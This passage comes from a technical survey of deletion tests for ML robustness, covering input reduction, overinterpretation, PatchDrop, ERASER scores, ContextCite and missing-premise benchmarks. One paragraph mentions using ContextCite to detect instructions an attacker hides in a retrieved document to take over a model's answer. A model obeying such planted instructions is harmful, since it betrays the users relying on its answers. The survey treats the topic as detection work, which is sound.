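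Only the 0.6-point change bears on brittleness, and it is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. It is a net figure, so wrong answers that became right may have cancelled out right answers that became wrong. The search also placed each control box to avoid labelled objects, without trying to make the model fail. A proper test for brittleness would search for the smallest deletion that changes the answer while leaving the evidence intact. If E is the set of elements that count as evidence, this means finding the x′ that minimises |x| − |x′| subject to D(x′) ≠ D(x) and E ⊆ x′ ⊆ x. Any changed answer found this way is a real failure, as long as E is enough to determine the answer.

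That last condition depends on who marked the evidence and how carefully. Muhamath used one object's box as the evidence for each question. An automated check accepted 176 of 250 candidate pictures, and the human check covered ten. Of the 170 control boxes, 138 overlapped a labelled object, so some may have hidden useful context. These flaws would mostly shrink the gap between evidence and control, and the gap is still large.

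### Small evidence and large evidence

In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) ran a similar comparison on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. They used 524 multiple-choice questions about details in high-resolution pictures, and masked either the region that held the evidence or a control region of equal area elsewhere. Accuracy was 59.2% with the control region masked and 37.0% with the evidence masked, a difference of 22.1 points. Masking the control region changed accuracy by only 1.1 points from the original pictures, which is within chance variation.

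They also divided the questions by how much of the picture the evidence filled.

| Area of the evidence | Questions | Accuracy, control masked (%) | Accuracy, evidence masked (%) | Loss (points) | Loss as a share of control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.21% | 174 | 70.1 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 39% |
| 0.21–2.4% | 175 | 62.3 | 37.1 | 25.1 | 40% |
| Over 2.4% | 175 | 45.1 | 31.4 | 13.7 | 30% |

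Wang and colleagues conclude that masking the evidence lowers accuracy more when the evidence is smaller. That is true in percentage points, but the model did much worse on the questions with large evidence to begin with, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. As a share of the control accuracy, the losses in the three groups are much closer, and lucky guesses, which masking can't remove, may account for some of the remaining difference. The groups also differ in the kinds of questions they contain. Masking lowered accuracy by 38.7 points on one benchmark, V*, which asks about a single small object, and by 12.6 points on the other, TreeBench, which has questions that relate several objects.

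In the table, hiding less than 0.25% of a picture reduced the model's accuracy by well over a third. This was the right outcome, since the questions were about what was hidden. The size of a minimum deletion set is therefore a poor robustness score unless the tester also knows what the set contains. If a tiny set contains all the evidence for the answer, its size doesn't show that the model lacks robustness.

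Wang and colleagues also did the reverse, deleting every token outside the evidence box after the model's vision component had turned each picture into tokens. Average accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 60.1% for the full picture and 38.0% when they kept an equally large set of other tokens instead. Average accuracy therefore didn't fall even under about the largest deletion a brittleness test can make. Results varied by benchmark, with accuracy falling 6.3 points on V*, where the model seems to use some of the surroundings, and rising 4.5 points on TreeBench. The remaining tokens may also carry traces of the rest of the picture, because the vision component had processed all of it before the deletion.

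### Confidence as the evidence disappears

Accuracy alone can't reveal insensitivity, because a wrong answer given without the evidence is a problem only if the model is confident in it. Muhamath therefore also tracked the probability that Qwen2.5-VL gave to the words of its own answer. The model was less confident on average when the evidence was fully masked. The average log probability per token fell from −0.318 on intact pictures to −0.570, equivalent to a drop in probability from about 0.73 to 0.57.

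The pattern was much less orderly within single trajectories. Confidence should fall, or at least not rise, each time the grey rectangle grows. It rose in 307 of the 704 steps (43.6%), and 162 of the 176 trajectories (92%) contained at least one rise. In one case, the model's confidence rose under light masking and again under full masking, when its answer had already changed from right to wrong.

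The 92% figure sounds worse than it is. Each trajectory has four steps, and if confidence were equally likely to rise or fall at each step, 94% of trajectories would contain a rise. The figure also counts a rise of 0.001 the same as a rise of 0.5. When the control area was masked, average confidence hardly changed, and 52.8% of the steps were rises. These results suggest that confidence is noisy from step to step, while its average moves in the right direction. A better measure of insensitivity would be the share of questions on which the model's confidence stays above a fixed level, such as 90%, after all the evidence is removed.

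Muhamath also trained a small add-on to estimate the answer's reliability from the model's internal values. Training it to lower its estimate as evidence disappears reduced how often the score rose instead, from 33.0% of cases to 30.3%. But the model's original confidence was better at identifying which answers to trust. Among the half of the answers rated highest by the original confidence, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 35.9% for the add-on. A score can therefore follow the evidence more closely within each question but be worse at comparing answers to different questions.

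### Questions cut down to a word or two

Researchers had been looking for insensitivity directly since at least 2018. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) reversed targeted deletion. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word with the least influence on the model's answer and stops when any further deletion would change that answer. The remaining words should be the ones that matter most. They also let the search try any of the five least influential words at each step, to find the shortest question that still gave the same answer.

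They tested it on three tasks, each with a neural network of the time. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by marking a phrase in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI, leaving the rest of the input unchanged.

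Most inputs shrank to one or two words. One SQuAD question asked what the inventor Nikola Tesla had spent an investor's money on. The model gave the same correct answer when the only word left was "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised before a match, and the accompanying paragraph gave locations for both the Broncos and another team, the Panthers. The method deleted "Broncos" first, so the question no longer identified a team, but the model kept giving the Broncos' location with about the same confidence.

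Feng and colleagues checked that the evidence was gone by giving one group of crowd workers 200 intact examples from each task and another group the reduced versions. The models had answered all the intact examples correctly and, by design, gave the same answers to the reduced versions. The table shows the workers' scores, which for SQuAD include partial credit for overlapping phrases.

| Task | People, intact (%) | People, reduced (%) |
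|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

This is strong evidence of insensitivity for SQuAD, VQA and the SNLI entailment pairs, but weaker evidence for the other two kinds of SNLI pair. People still recognised 60.6% of the contradictions, nearly twice what guessing among three options would give, so those reduced sentences can't have been as uninformative as the paper suggests. For the "neither" pairs, people were right only about half the time even with the full sentences, so their accuracy could not fall far.

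Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to give low confidence on a broken question. To test this, they trained the models further, rewarding them for spreading their probability over many answers on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal questions barely changed. The shortest SQuAD questions that preserved the model's answer grew from 2.27 words to 4.97 on average, and people's score on them rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. Training on randomly shortened questions of the same length brought no such improvement, so the gains depended on which words the search deleted.

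### Five per cent of the pixels

The equivalent for images is the sufficient input subset, which Carter and three colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a minimal set of pixels S that keeps the model's confidence in its answer above a chosen threshold τ when every other pixel is masked. The condition is f_c(x_S) ≥ τ, where f_c(x_S) is the model's confidence in class c when it sees only the pixels in S. This search removes as much as possible without changing the answer, unlike the search for a minimum deletion set, which looks for the smallest deletion that changes it.

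In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. The search repeatedly masks the remaining pixel whose removal lowers the model's confidence least. For larger pictures, they saved time by ranking the pixels with gradients and masking many at once, which finds valid sets that may be bigger than necessary.

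On CIFAR-10, the sets that kept confidence at 99% or more contained on average less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 pixels. The table gives accuracy for three networks. The first three columns of figures are for networks trained on full pictures, and the last two are for new networks that saw only 5% of each picture in training and testing.

| Network | Full picture (%) | 5% chosen by the search (%) | 5% at random (%) | New network, chosen 5% (%) | New network, random 5% (%) |
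|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The networks were almost as accurate on the chosen 5% of pixels as on the full pictures, and slightly more confident. Four people who looked at 100 such pixel subsets classified 19.2% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown intact CIFAR-10 pictures. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model finds strong support for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. A network trained to resist small adversarial perturbations also overinterpreted.

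The original networks did no better than guessing on random fragments. A tester who tried only random deletion would therefore conclude that the networks respond strongly to missing evidence. The tester would miss their insensitivity, just as a tester who deletes points at random misses brittleness.

On ImageNet, whose pictures are larger, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9.1% of a picture's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Those pixels were mostly near the borders, away from the object. In a picture of a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light they were in the sky.

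It is less certain whether these fragments are real statistical patterns in the data. Carter and colleagues argue that they are, because new networks trained only on the chosen pixels reach nearly full accuracy. But the search chose those pixels to preserve the original network's answer, so the selection itself may reveal the answer, as the hole in the shape of sunglasses did. A new network could learn to infer the answer from the selection, which would explain why its accuracy is so close to the original's. A random selection doesn't contain this information, and new networks trained on random pixels reached only about half.

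Transfer between networks supports the same conclusion. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own fragments correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified 25.8% of them correctly. If the fragments held patterns that any network would learn from the data, the second network should have done better. Carter and colleagues read the result as a sign that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own selection of them. The original network was still confident without evidence, regardless of where the patterns came from.

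These networks are old and small, so it isn't safe to assume that current models also answer from 50 pixels. The experiments on the two Qwen models suggest that newer systems do respond, at least on average, when evidence is removed. But neither experiment searched for the worst case, which Feng and Carter did.

### Asking other models whether the answer survives

A changed answer is reasonable, not brittle, if the altered input no longer determines the correct answer. When the evidence for the answer hasn't been marked, a label check can test this with less work. Models other than the one being tested receive the altered input without being told the correct answer, and the change counts as a failure only if they can still find that answer.

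Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a check in *DecisionRobust*, a benchmark for decision models, which return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score instead of written text. Their attacks misspell words, swap words and rewrite sentences rather than delete elements, but they also test whether the answer stays the same. They built the text attacks by repeatedly querying one model, Jev, and made 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 inputs. For the check, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both had to answer each version correctly.

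At least one attack succeeded on 69.7% of the inputs that Jev had originally answered correctly before the check, and on 36.6% after it. So for nearly half of the inputs on which an attack had succeeded, there was no altered version that fooled Jev but from which the two outside models could still recover the answer.

The effect differed greatly between tasks and methods. On judgements about a robot arm's grip and progress, TextFooler, which swaps words, succeeded on 80.8% of inputs before the check and 3.8% after it. DeepWordBug, which introduces misspellings, fell from 48.7% to 33.3%. Most of TextFooler's successes probably came from changing what the text meant, so its higher success rate before the check doesn't show that it is the stronger attack.

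The image results, for which Claude Sonnet 5 replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the second judge, are closer to what a deletion tester should expect. Blurring fooled one image model, Imajev-4B, on 40.0% of inputs before the check and 14.8% after it. The rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% for lower resolution and from 10.0% to 6.8% for changes in brightness. The check therefore removed about two thirds of the successes for blur and low resolution, which remove detail, but only a third for brightness. Deletion removes information by definition, so a tester who skips the check could overstate brittleness by at least as much as with blur or low resolution.

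Lan and colleagues also sent each unchanged text to Jev eight times. In 15 of the 16 groups of tasks, at most 4.2% of the initially correct answers went wrong in at least one repeat. In the remaining group, which was small and covered security incidents, 10% did. A deletion test on a model that varies like this needs the same baseline, because some answers would have changed without any deletion.

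### Where model judges go wrong

A label check can reject real failures. If two judges each recover the answer from 90% of valid inputs, and their mistakes are unrelated, both succeed on only 81%, and the tester discards the other 19% of valid inputs. Difficult tasks make this worse. One group in *DecisionRobust* asks whether a price will rise or fall, and the success rate against Jev on that group dropped from 85.9% to 19.7%. Judges that can't forecast the price from the original text won't forecast it from an altered version either, so the drop may have little to do with the alterations. Testers can correct for this by also giving the judges the intact inputs and excluding any they get wrong.

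The opposite mistake matters more for insensitivity. A judge may find the right answer without evidence, using the same shortcut as the model under test, and wrongly conclude that the evidence is still there. The two older experiments suggest how often this could happen. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI sentences to a second model with a different design, it repeated the first model's answer 81.3% of the time, although people could make little sense of many of the sentences. A tester using that second model as the judge would have recorded most of those cases as robust behaviour. The mistake would have been less common with the CIFAR-10 fragments, because other networks classified fewer than 30% of them correctly. Agreement between models is informative only if they don't share shortcuts, which is hard to establish for large models trained on similar text. Some of these models can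 answer questions about a picture without seeing it.

The main reason to include human reviewers is that they don't share those shortcuts, or at least not all of them. Lan and colleagues had people judge every text edit in their final set of 141, but the drop from 69.7% to 36.6% was measured before that review. Human checking might lower the figure further by catching edits that changed the meaning but happened to leave the answer recoverable.

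The check needs people who haven't seen the intact input, because those who have will fill in the missing parts from memory. Feng and colleagues therefore used separate groups, and Carter and colleagues showed each picture's smallest fragment before the larger ones. The people who judged the CIFAR-10 fragments had to pick one of ten classes. A "can't tell" option would have separated guesses from recognition. The check also needs a score for intact inputs, as the "neither" pairs in SNLI show.

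Even after a careful human check, people can disagree about what it means for an input to "determine the answer". Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels classified about half of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so scattered pixels contain information that a person may not be able to use. A model that uses this information is doing well by a statistical standard, but by the human standard adopted here, it is giving an answer that no person could check. The human standard is suitable when somebody has to review the decision, and the statistical one when only the error rate matters. A tester can report both by separating the reduced inputs that people can still classify from those that only models can.

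This kind of check would take little work for the point clouds. People who had never seen the originals could classify 200 of the reduced scans that PointNet got wrong. The share they classified correctly would estimate the share of brittle failures to within about 7 percentage points.

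## Deletion tests on images and text

To run a deletion test on a photograph or a document, the tester has to choose a unit to delete, such as a pixel, a patch, a word or a whole passage, and the choice affects the result. A point cloud is already divided into points.

### People partly hidden from a camera

One practical reason to delete parts of images is that pedestrian detectors have to recognize people who are partly hidden. In 2013, Markus Mathias and colleagues trained 16 classifiers, each for a different pattern of hidden body parts, and outperformed earlier detectors on three pedestrian datasets. In 2018, Junhyug Noh and colleagues modified four existing detectors to score parts of the body separately, so that hidden legs would not lower the whole person's score too much. This improved detection on two datasets of street scenes.

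These datasets contain photographs of people hidden by something in the scene. The photographs have no unobstructed version, so we can't tell whether the detector would have found the same person in full view. A deletion test provides both versions, although its obstruction is artificial.

### Dropping patches from photographs

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, introduced a simple test of this kind called PatchDrop.

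1. Take a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and divide it into a 14 × 14 grid, which gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Choose patches at random, or start with the most salient or the least salient ones. Salient here means belonging to the main object in the picture.
3. Turn the chosen patches black and run the classifier.
4. Check whether the classifier still gives the correct label.

The test used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, and results for the random version were averaged over five runs. With half of each picture deleted, the vision transformer DeiT-S was right about 70% of the time. ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size, was right 0.1% of the time, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. With 90% of each picture deleted, the larger DeiT-B still reached 37%. RegNetY, a newer convolutional network, did better than ResNet50 but worse than even the smallest DeiT.

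Naseer and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, including inside a black patch, whereas a transformer calculates its attention weights from the picture's content and can give black patches little weight. Their maps show that the later layers of DeiT-B concentrate on the remaining patches. They also found that the correlation between a network's final internal summaries of intact and half-deleted pictures was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet50.

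Differences in training could also matter, because DeiT is usually trained on heavily altered pictures. But the transformers still did better when both kinds of network learned from pictures with repainted textures, with no further alterations for DeiT.

ResNet50's 0.1% accuracy in PatchDrop probably comes mostly from its reaction to black areas rather than the loss of half the picture. Layer masking, which lets a convolutional network work around the gaps, preserved most of ResNet-50's accuracy at the same level of deletion. Naseer and colleagues provide more evidence in an appendix. They shrank each photograph to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 × 224 square, so the whole scene was still visible in less detail, but about two thirds of the square was black. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these pictures correctly, and ResNet50 classified 5.4% correctly. ResNet50's reaction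 to black areas is a real weakness, since the content is still visible, but it doesn't show that the network's decisions depend on a few patches.

### Salient to whom?

Naseer and colleagues identified salient patches with DINO, a separate vision transformer trained on images without labels. DINO's attention tends to concentrate on the main object, so they ranked patches by how much attention each received in its last layer. They measured deletion as a share of this attention rather than of the image's area, so deleting 50% of the foreground may remove only 10% of the pixels.

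Salient PatchDrop is a weaker test than targeted deletion because it removes what stands out to DINO, while the tested model may depend on something else. For example, Inception v3 could recognise a pizza from pixels around the plate and table. Salient PatchDrop would remove the pizza but might leave those pixels in place, so it could miss the patches the model needs and fail to reveal its shortcut.

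In one set of results, deleting patches by salience seems to have done only modestly more damage than deleting them at random. DeiT-B scored 81.7% on intact pictures, 75.5% after Naseer and colleagues deleted a random half of the patches, and 68.1% and 71.3% after two deletions guided by DINO, one of salient patches and one of non-salient patches. It is unclear which of the last two scores belongs to which deletion, because the caption describes the salient deletion as removing background and the non-salient one as removing foreground. Either way, the guided deletions lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points more than random deletion, although they may have removed different amounts of the picture.

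An advantage of using DINO is that every model sees the same altered pictures, so no model looks robust just because its own gradients fail to identify the inputs it depends on, as happened with the street-scene detectors. The non-salient version also comes closer to testing brittleness, because it leaves most of the object visible. After salient deletion the object may be gone, so a wrong answer may be reasonable.

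### The same test on models that answer questions

In *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024) repeated PatchDrop on three models of the LLaVA family. They used the same three ways of choosing patches, with a small version of DINO as the guide. Each LLaVA model passes a picture through a vision transformer, converts the result into tokens and gives them to a language model together with a question.

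On AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about labelled diagrams, the models still answered some questions correctly with 50% to 70% of the patches deleted. Lee and colleagues call this robustness and credit the vision transformer, but they acknowledge that a model may favour certain answer options regardless of the picture. Accuracy on completely black pictures would give the necessary baseline, because it can't come from surviving patches.

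Another of their experiments shows why the baseline matters. They had a model caption each picture in MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about charts and figures, and had an image generator draw a new picture from the caption. The new pictures kept the general subject but lost the numbers and distorted the charts.

| Model | Accuracy, original picture (%) | Accuracy, redrawn picture (%) |
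|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 32.0 | 27.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 61.8 | 37.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 lost less than 2 percentage points, but its accuracy was already low, and it often answered "1" to free-form questions. Many of the questions that the models got right asked for the smallest value, so "1" was a good guess even without the chart. LLaVA-OneVision answered "1" far less often and lost 24.8 points. A deletion test would make LLaVA-1.5 look very robust, but LLaVA-OneVision behaved better, because the redrawn pictures no longer contained the evidence for many of the answers.

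### Comparing the regions that models and people use

A deletion test can also show whether a model relies on the same parts of a picture as a person does. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, tested this with nine models from 2017 to 2025, ending with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They used 100 ordinary photographs and 100 film scenes with complex social behaviour. They made three versions of each picture, covering about a third of it with a soft-edged black mask in a different position each time, and asked models and people to describe each version in a sentence. Twenty people described each version, and nobody saw the same picture twice.

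To measure a mask's effect, the researchers turned each description into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning and compared it with a description of the intact picture. One scene showed people fleeing a fire while a woman looked back. When a mask covered the fire, the example descriptions from a person and from a 2023 Gemini model both no longer mentioned it, and when another mask covered the woman, both no longer mentioned her.

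Murlidaran and Eckstein then correlated the three effects for a model with the three for people. They recorded a "spatial dependence error" if the correlation was more than two standard deviations below the average correlation between people. The newer models made almost no errors of other kinds, such as missing an object or inventing one, but they still made some spatial dependence errors. These errors became less common on the film scenes over the decade, but their rate hardly changed on the ordinary photographs.

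The result is plausible, but it rests on a correlation calculated from only three pairs of numbers, which is often extreme by chance. If the numbers were independent and normally distributed, the correlation would lie beyond ±0.9 about 29% of the time. Using more and smaller masks would make it less noisy. These errors also came with smaller losses in description quality than any other kind of error, so a model can apparently use different regions from people and still describe the scene well.

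### Erasing words

Deleting words to study a classifier predates PatchDrop by several years. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, removed words from film reviews and measured how the model's loss changed. If S(x) is the loss on a text and S(x without w) is the loss after deleting the word w, the influence score of w is

I(w) = [S(x without w) − S(x)] / S(x),

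averaged over the texts that contain the word. (The formula as printed subtracts in the opposite order, which would give negative scores to the words that help most, but the published scores follow the order used here.) This is leave-one-out with a division by the original loss.

Dividing by the original loss makes scores hard to compare. If deleting a word lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss rises from 0.010 to 0.105 and the score is about 9.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.2 scores about 2.1, although it is far more likely to change the answer. Li and colleagues found that the word "greatest" scored 9.5 on their most accurate network, 5.6 on a simpler one and 0.7 on the simplest. They suggest that the better networks have gates that help them focus on words expressing an opinion. If those networks are also more confident on intact texts, that could explain part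 of the pattern.

Whatever the cause, the most accurate network was the most sensitive to losing these words. This sensitivity doesn't suggest the network is fragile, because a word such as "greatest" is often the evidence for the answer.

Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. One positive review read "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and deleting "skip" reduced the loss by 83%. The model had apparently treated "skip" as a criticism of the film. An accuracy figure alone can't identify a specific error like this.

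### Searching for the smallest set of words

Li and colleagues also looked for the minimum deletion set, stating the problem almost exactly as Wicker and Kwiatkowska later did for point clouds. They trained a second model, called a policy, to keep or remove each word in a text. The policy receives a reward of 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of words removed, if the tested model's label changes, and no reward otherwise. Changing the label by removing four words therefore gives a reward of 0.25, while changing it by removing eight gives 0.125.

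The reward is reduced by a penalty γ each time the policy switches between keeping and removing words within a sentence. This encourages the policy to remove whole phrases, which makes the result easier to understand, but it can also favor a larger set. Suppose the policy can change the label by removing either three scattered words or a run of four, all in the middle of a sentence. Removing the scattered words takes six switches and gives a reward of 1/3 − 6γ, while removing the run takes two and gives 1/4 − 2γ. The run has the higher reward whenever γ is above about 0.021. The method also never restores unneeded words, so its sets may not be irreducible.

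Li and colleagues compared a standard recurrent network with a memory network, which uses attention to pick out relevant words and sentences. They tested both on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which averaged 120 words and had separate ratings from 1 to 5 for rooms, service, location and value. Changing the recurrent network's rating took more deletions, and some of the deleted passages were about a different aspect of the hotel from the one being rated.

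They counted this against the recurrent network because it made the network's decisions harder to explain. A robustness score based on the size of the minimum deletion set would rank the network higher for the same result. But a network that spreads its decision over irrelevant text may need many deletions because it has not found the relevant sentence. The recurrent network was only 29.8% accurate on room ratings, compared with 39.4% for a memory-type model.

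### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work with text often use two scores that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for a benchmark of seven datasets. Both concern a rationale r, which is a set of words supposed to explain an answer. If m(x) is the model's confidence in its original answer when it reads the text x, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

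sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only the rationale is kept, so a low value means the rationale is enough by itself.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" is positive. The table compares two possible rationales, using made-up confidence values.

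| Rationale | Confidence without it | Comprehensiveness | Confidence on it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting is superb | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.97 | −0.07 |
| the plot | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The first rationale does well on both scores. Its sufficiency is negative because the classifier is more confident without the criticism of the plot. The second does badly on both, since deleting it barely lowers the classifier's confidence, and the classifier is less confident with it alone than with the full text.

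The scores measure robustness if r is the evidence that people marked, not the words that the model chose. A low comprehensiveness score then suggests insensitivity, because the model stays confident without the evidence. A high sufficiency score suggests brittleness, because the model loses confidence when irrelevant text is deleted. This only works if people marked all the evidence. If two sentences each prove the answer and an annotator marked only one, deleting that one should change nothing. DeYoung and colleagues noticed this problem and paid for more exhaustive marking on some of the datasets.

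They used the scores to compare ways of ranking words. For each ranking, they deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averaged the loss of confidence. The table shows results for the five datasets on which they used BERT. A higher figure means the deletions reduced the model's confidence more.

| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
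| e-SNLI, pairs of sentences | 16 | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |
| CoS-E, common-sense questions | 28 | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 303 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| FEVER, checking claims | 327 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |

Attention did barely better than chance on three of the five. LIME did best on all of them, but it infers its scores from trial deletions, so the test measures roughly what LIME was built to predict. On film reviews, the attention ranking agreed better than LIME with the words people marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale up to 1), yet deleting LIME's words hurt the model more. A tester who deletes the words that look important to a person will therefore underestimate the possible damage, as with salient patches.

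The objection that Crothers and colleagues raised about masked text applies to all these figures, because a review missing half its words is unlike anything in the training data.

### Sentences in a long prompt

Language models often answer from documents placed in their prompt, known as the context. Deleting single words from a context of several thousand words would take many runs and leave broken sentences, so testers usually delete larger pieces. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores each sentence of the context by how much the model's answer depends on it.

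1. Have the model answer the question with the full context, and keep the answer.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences, each with a chance of one half, and calculate the probability p that the model would write the same answer. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
3. Convert each p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p must stay between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this number from which sentences were present, using LASSO, a method that sets most of the weights to zero. The weight of a sentence is its influence score.

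Setting most weights to zero makes sense because a given statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the top one, three or five sentences and measuring how far the log probability of the original answer fell. On three sets of questions and news articles, the scores from 32 runs matched or beat those from leave-one-out, attention and gradients.

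Deleting random groups also helps when inputs are redundant. In the earlier example of max(a, b) + c, with a and b worth 3 and c worth 1, leave-one-out missed a and b, the two elements of the minimum deletion set. A weighted sum fitted to all eight subsets gives a and b 1.5 each and c only 1, so it ranks them above c. This advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. If five sentences state the same fact, a random half of the context rarely omits all five, and each sentence receives only a sixteenth of their joint effect. Retrieved documents often repeat one another, so a tester should group sentences that state the same fact and delete them together.

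The scores also reveal instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document to take over the model's answer. In more than 95% of the cases that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested, the hidden instruction was the most influential sentence. Here the tester wants the deletion to change the answer.

The probability can fall even when the decision stays the same, because the method measures the chance of the same wording, and a model may word the same answer differently after losing a sentence. A deletion test should therefore use these scores only to choose what to delete, then have the model answer again and compare the meaning of the two answers. If the meaning hasn't changed, the model may be using a fact it learned in training, which is acceptable for a general assistant but not for a system that must answer only from the documents it receives.

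### Missing premises

Unlike a classifier, a language model can decline to answer when a deletion removes something necessary. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested whether models do so. They call a premise essential if the full set of premises gives a question exactly one valid answer and the set without that premise doesn't. For example, a runner who does three 60-metre sprints 3 times a week covers 540 metres a week, but that total can't be determined without the length of a sprint.

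They removed one numerical condition from each of 582 school-level problems in the GSM8K dataset, and human reviewers discarded any problems that were still solvable. They did the same by hand for 58 competition problems from MATH. The table shows how often five models declined to answer or asked for the missing information, and how long their responses were.

| Model | Abstained, GSM8K intact (%) | Abstained, premise missing (%) | Abstained, MATH premise missing (%) | Tokens, GSM8K intact | Tokens, premise missing |
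|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 46.9 | 15.4 | 212 | 202 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.5 | 54.5 | 5.8 | 156 | 103 |
| o1 | 0.3 | 55.7 | 30.8 | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | 1.4 | 23.7 | 11.5 | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.2 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 1,226 | 3,246 |

The intact problems serve as a control. The models almost never declined those, so the abstentions in the next column are responses to the missing premise. But even the best model in the table answered more than two fifths of the unanswerable GSM8K problems. This is strong evidence that these models are insensitive to missing premises, although they date from 2024 and early 2025 and the rates may not apply to newer ones.

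Fan and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length handle missing premises worse than other models. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini fit this conclusion, but o1, also a reasoning model, abstained most often of the five models on both datasets. The effect on length was more consistent, since all three reasoning models wrote at least twice as much when a premise was missing, while the other two wrote slightly less. The reasoning models often identified the gap early but kept generating guesses about what the user had meant. The failure therefore lies partly in what the models do after they detect the deletion.

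A model can also respond well without abstaining. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes five responses: silently inventing the missing premise, openly stating an assumption, declining, giving a conditional answer that depends on the unknown value, and asking for that value. In the runner example, "9 times the length of a sprint" would be a correct conditional answer. The paper's benchmark of 274 human-checked problems ranks asking and conditional answers above a plain refusal. A test that records only whether the model abstained would count the conditional answer as a failure.

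Deleting a premise can also test for brittleness, if the problem can be solved without it. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a procedure that could supply both essential and redundant premises for deletion tests. The procedure removes a random sentence containing a number and asks a language model whether the problem is still solvable. It labels the sentence redundant if so and essential if not. The procedure was designed to produce training data about essential premises, but its redundant sentences would make good matched controls. A model should decline to answer or ask for the missing information after losing an essential sentence, and keep its answer after losing a redundant one. The labels are only as reliable as the model that assigns them, so a sample needs checking by hand.

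The wording of the gap also matters. *RefusalBench* (2025) contains passages that lack the answer to a question. Some replace a price with "an undisclosed amount", which makes it obvious that something is missing. Others, which the benchmark places at a higher intensity, leave out the person who acted. For a question about who stole some data, the passage reads only "Valuable data was stolen overnight." That sentence is complete and natural, so the gap is harder to notice. The placeholder is a fill-in value, and a model that declines to answer only when it sees one may be reacting to the phrase rather than to the missing information.

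### How the size of an element changes the result

The tests on images and text differ enormously in how many elements they make available for deletion.

| Element | Elements in one input | Runs to test every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel in a 224 × 224 photograph | 50,176 | about 1.26 billion |
| Patch of 16 × 16 pixels | 196 | 19,110 |
| Third of a picture | 3 | 3 |
| Word in an average hotel review | 120 | 7,140 |
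| Sentence in the *ContextCite* example | 98 | 4,753 |

Large elements make a thorough search practical, but they can make it harder to tell what the model used. If masking a third of a picture changes the answer, the cause may be the object, something beside it or both together. Deleting large elements is also more likely to remove all the evidence at once. When Naseer and colleagues repeated PatchDrop with a coarse 4 × 4 grid, the gap between transformers and ResNet50 narrowed considerably at high levels of deletion. They suggest that such large holes often leave no trace of the object for either kind of network to use.

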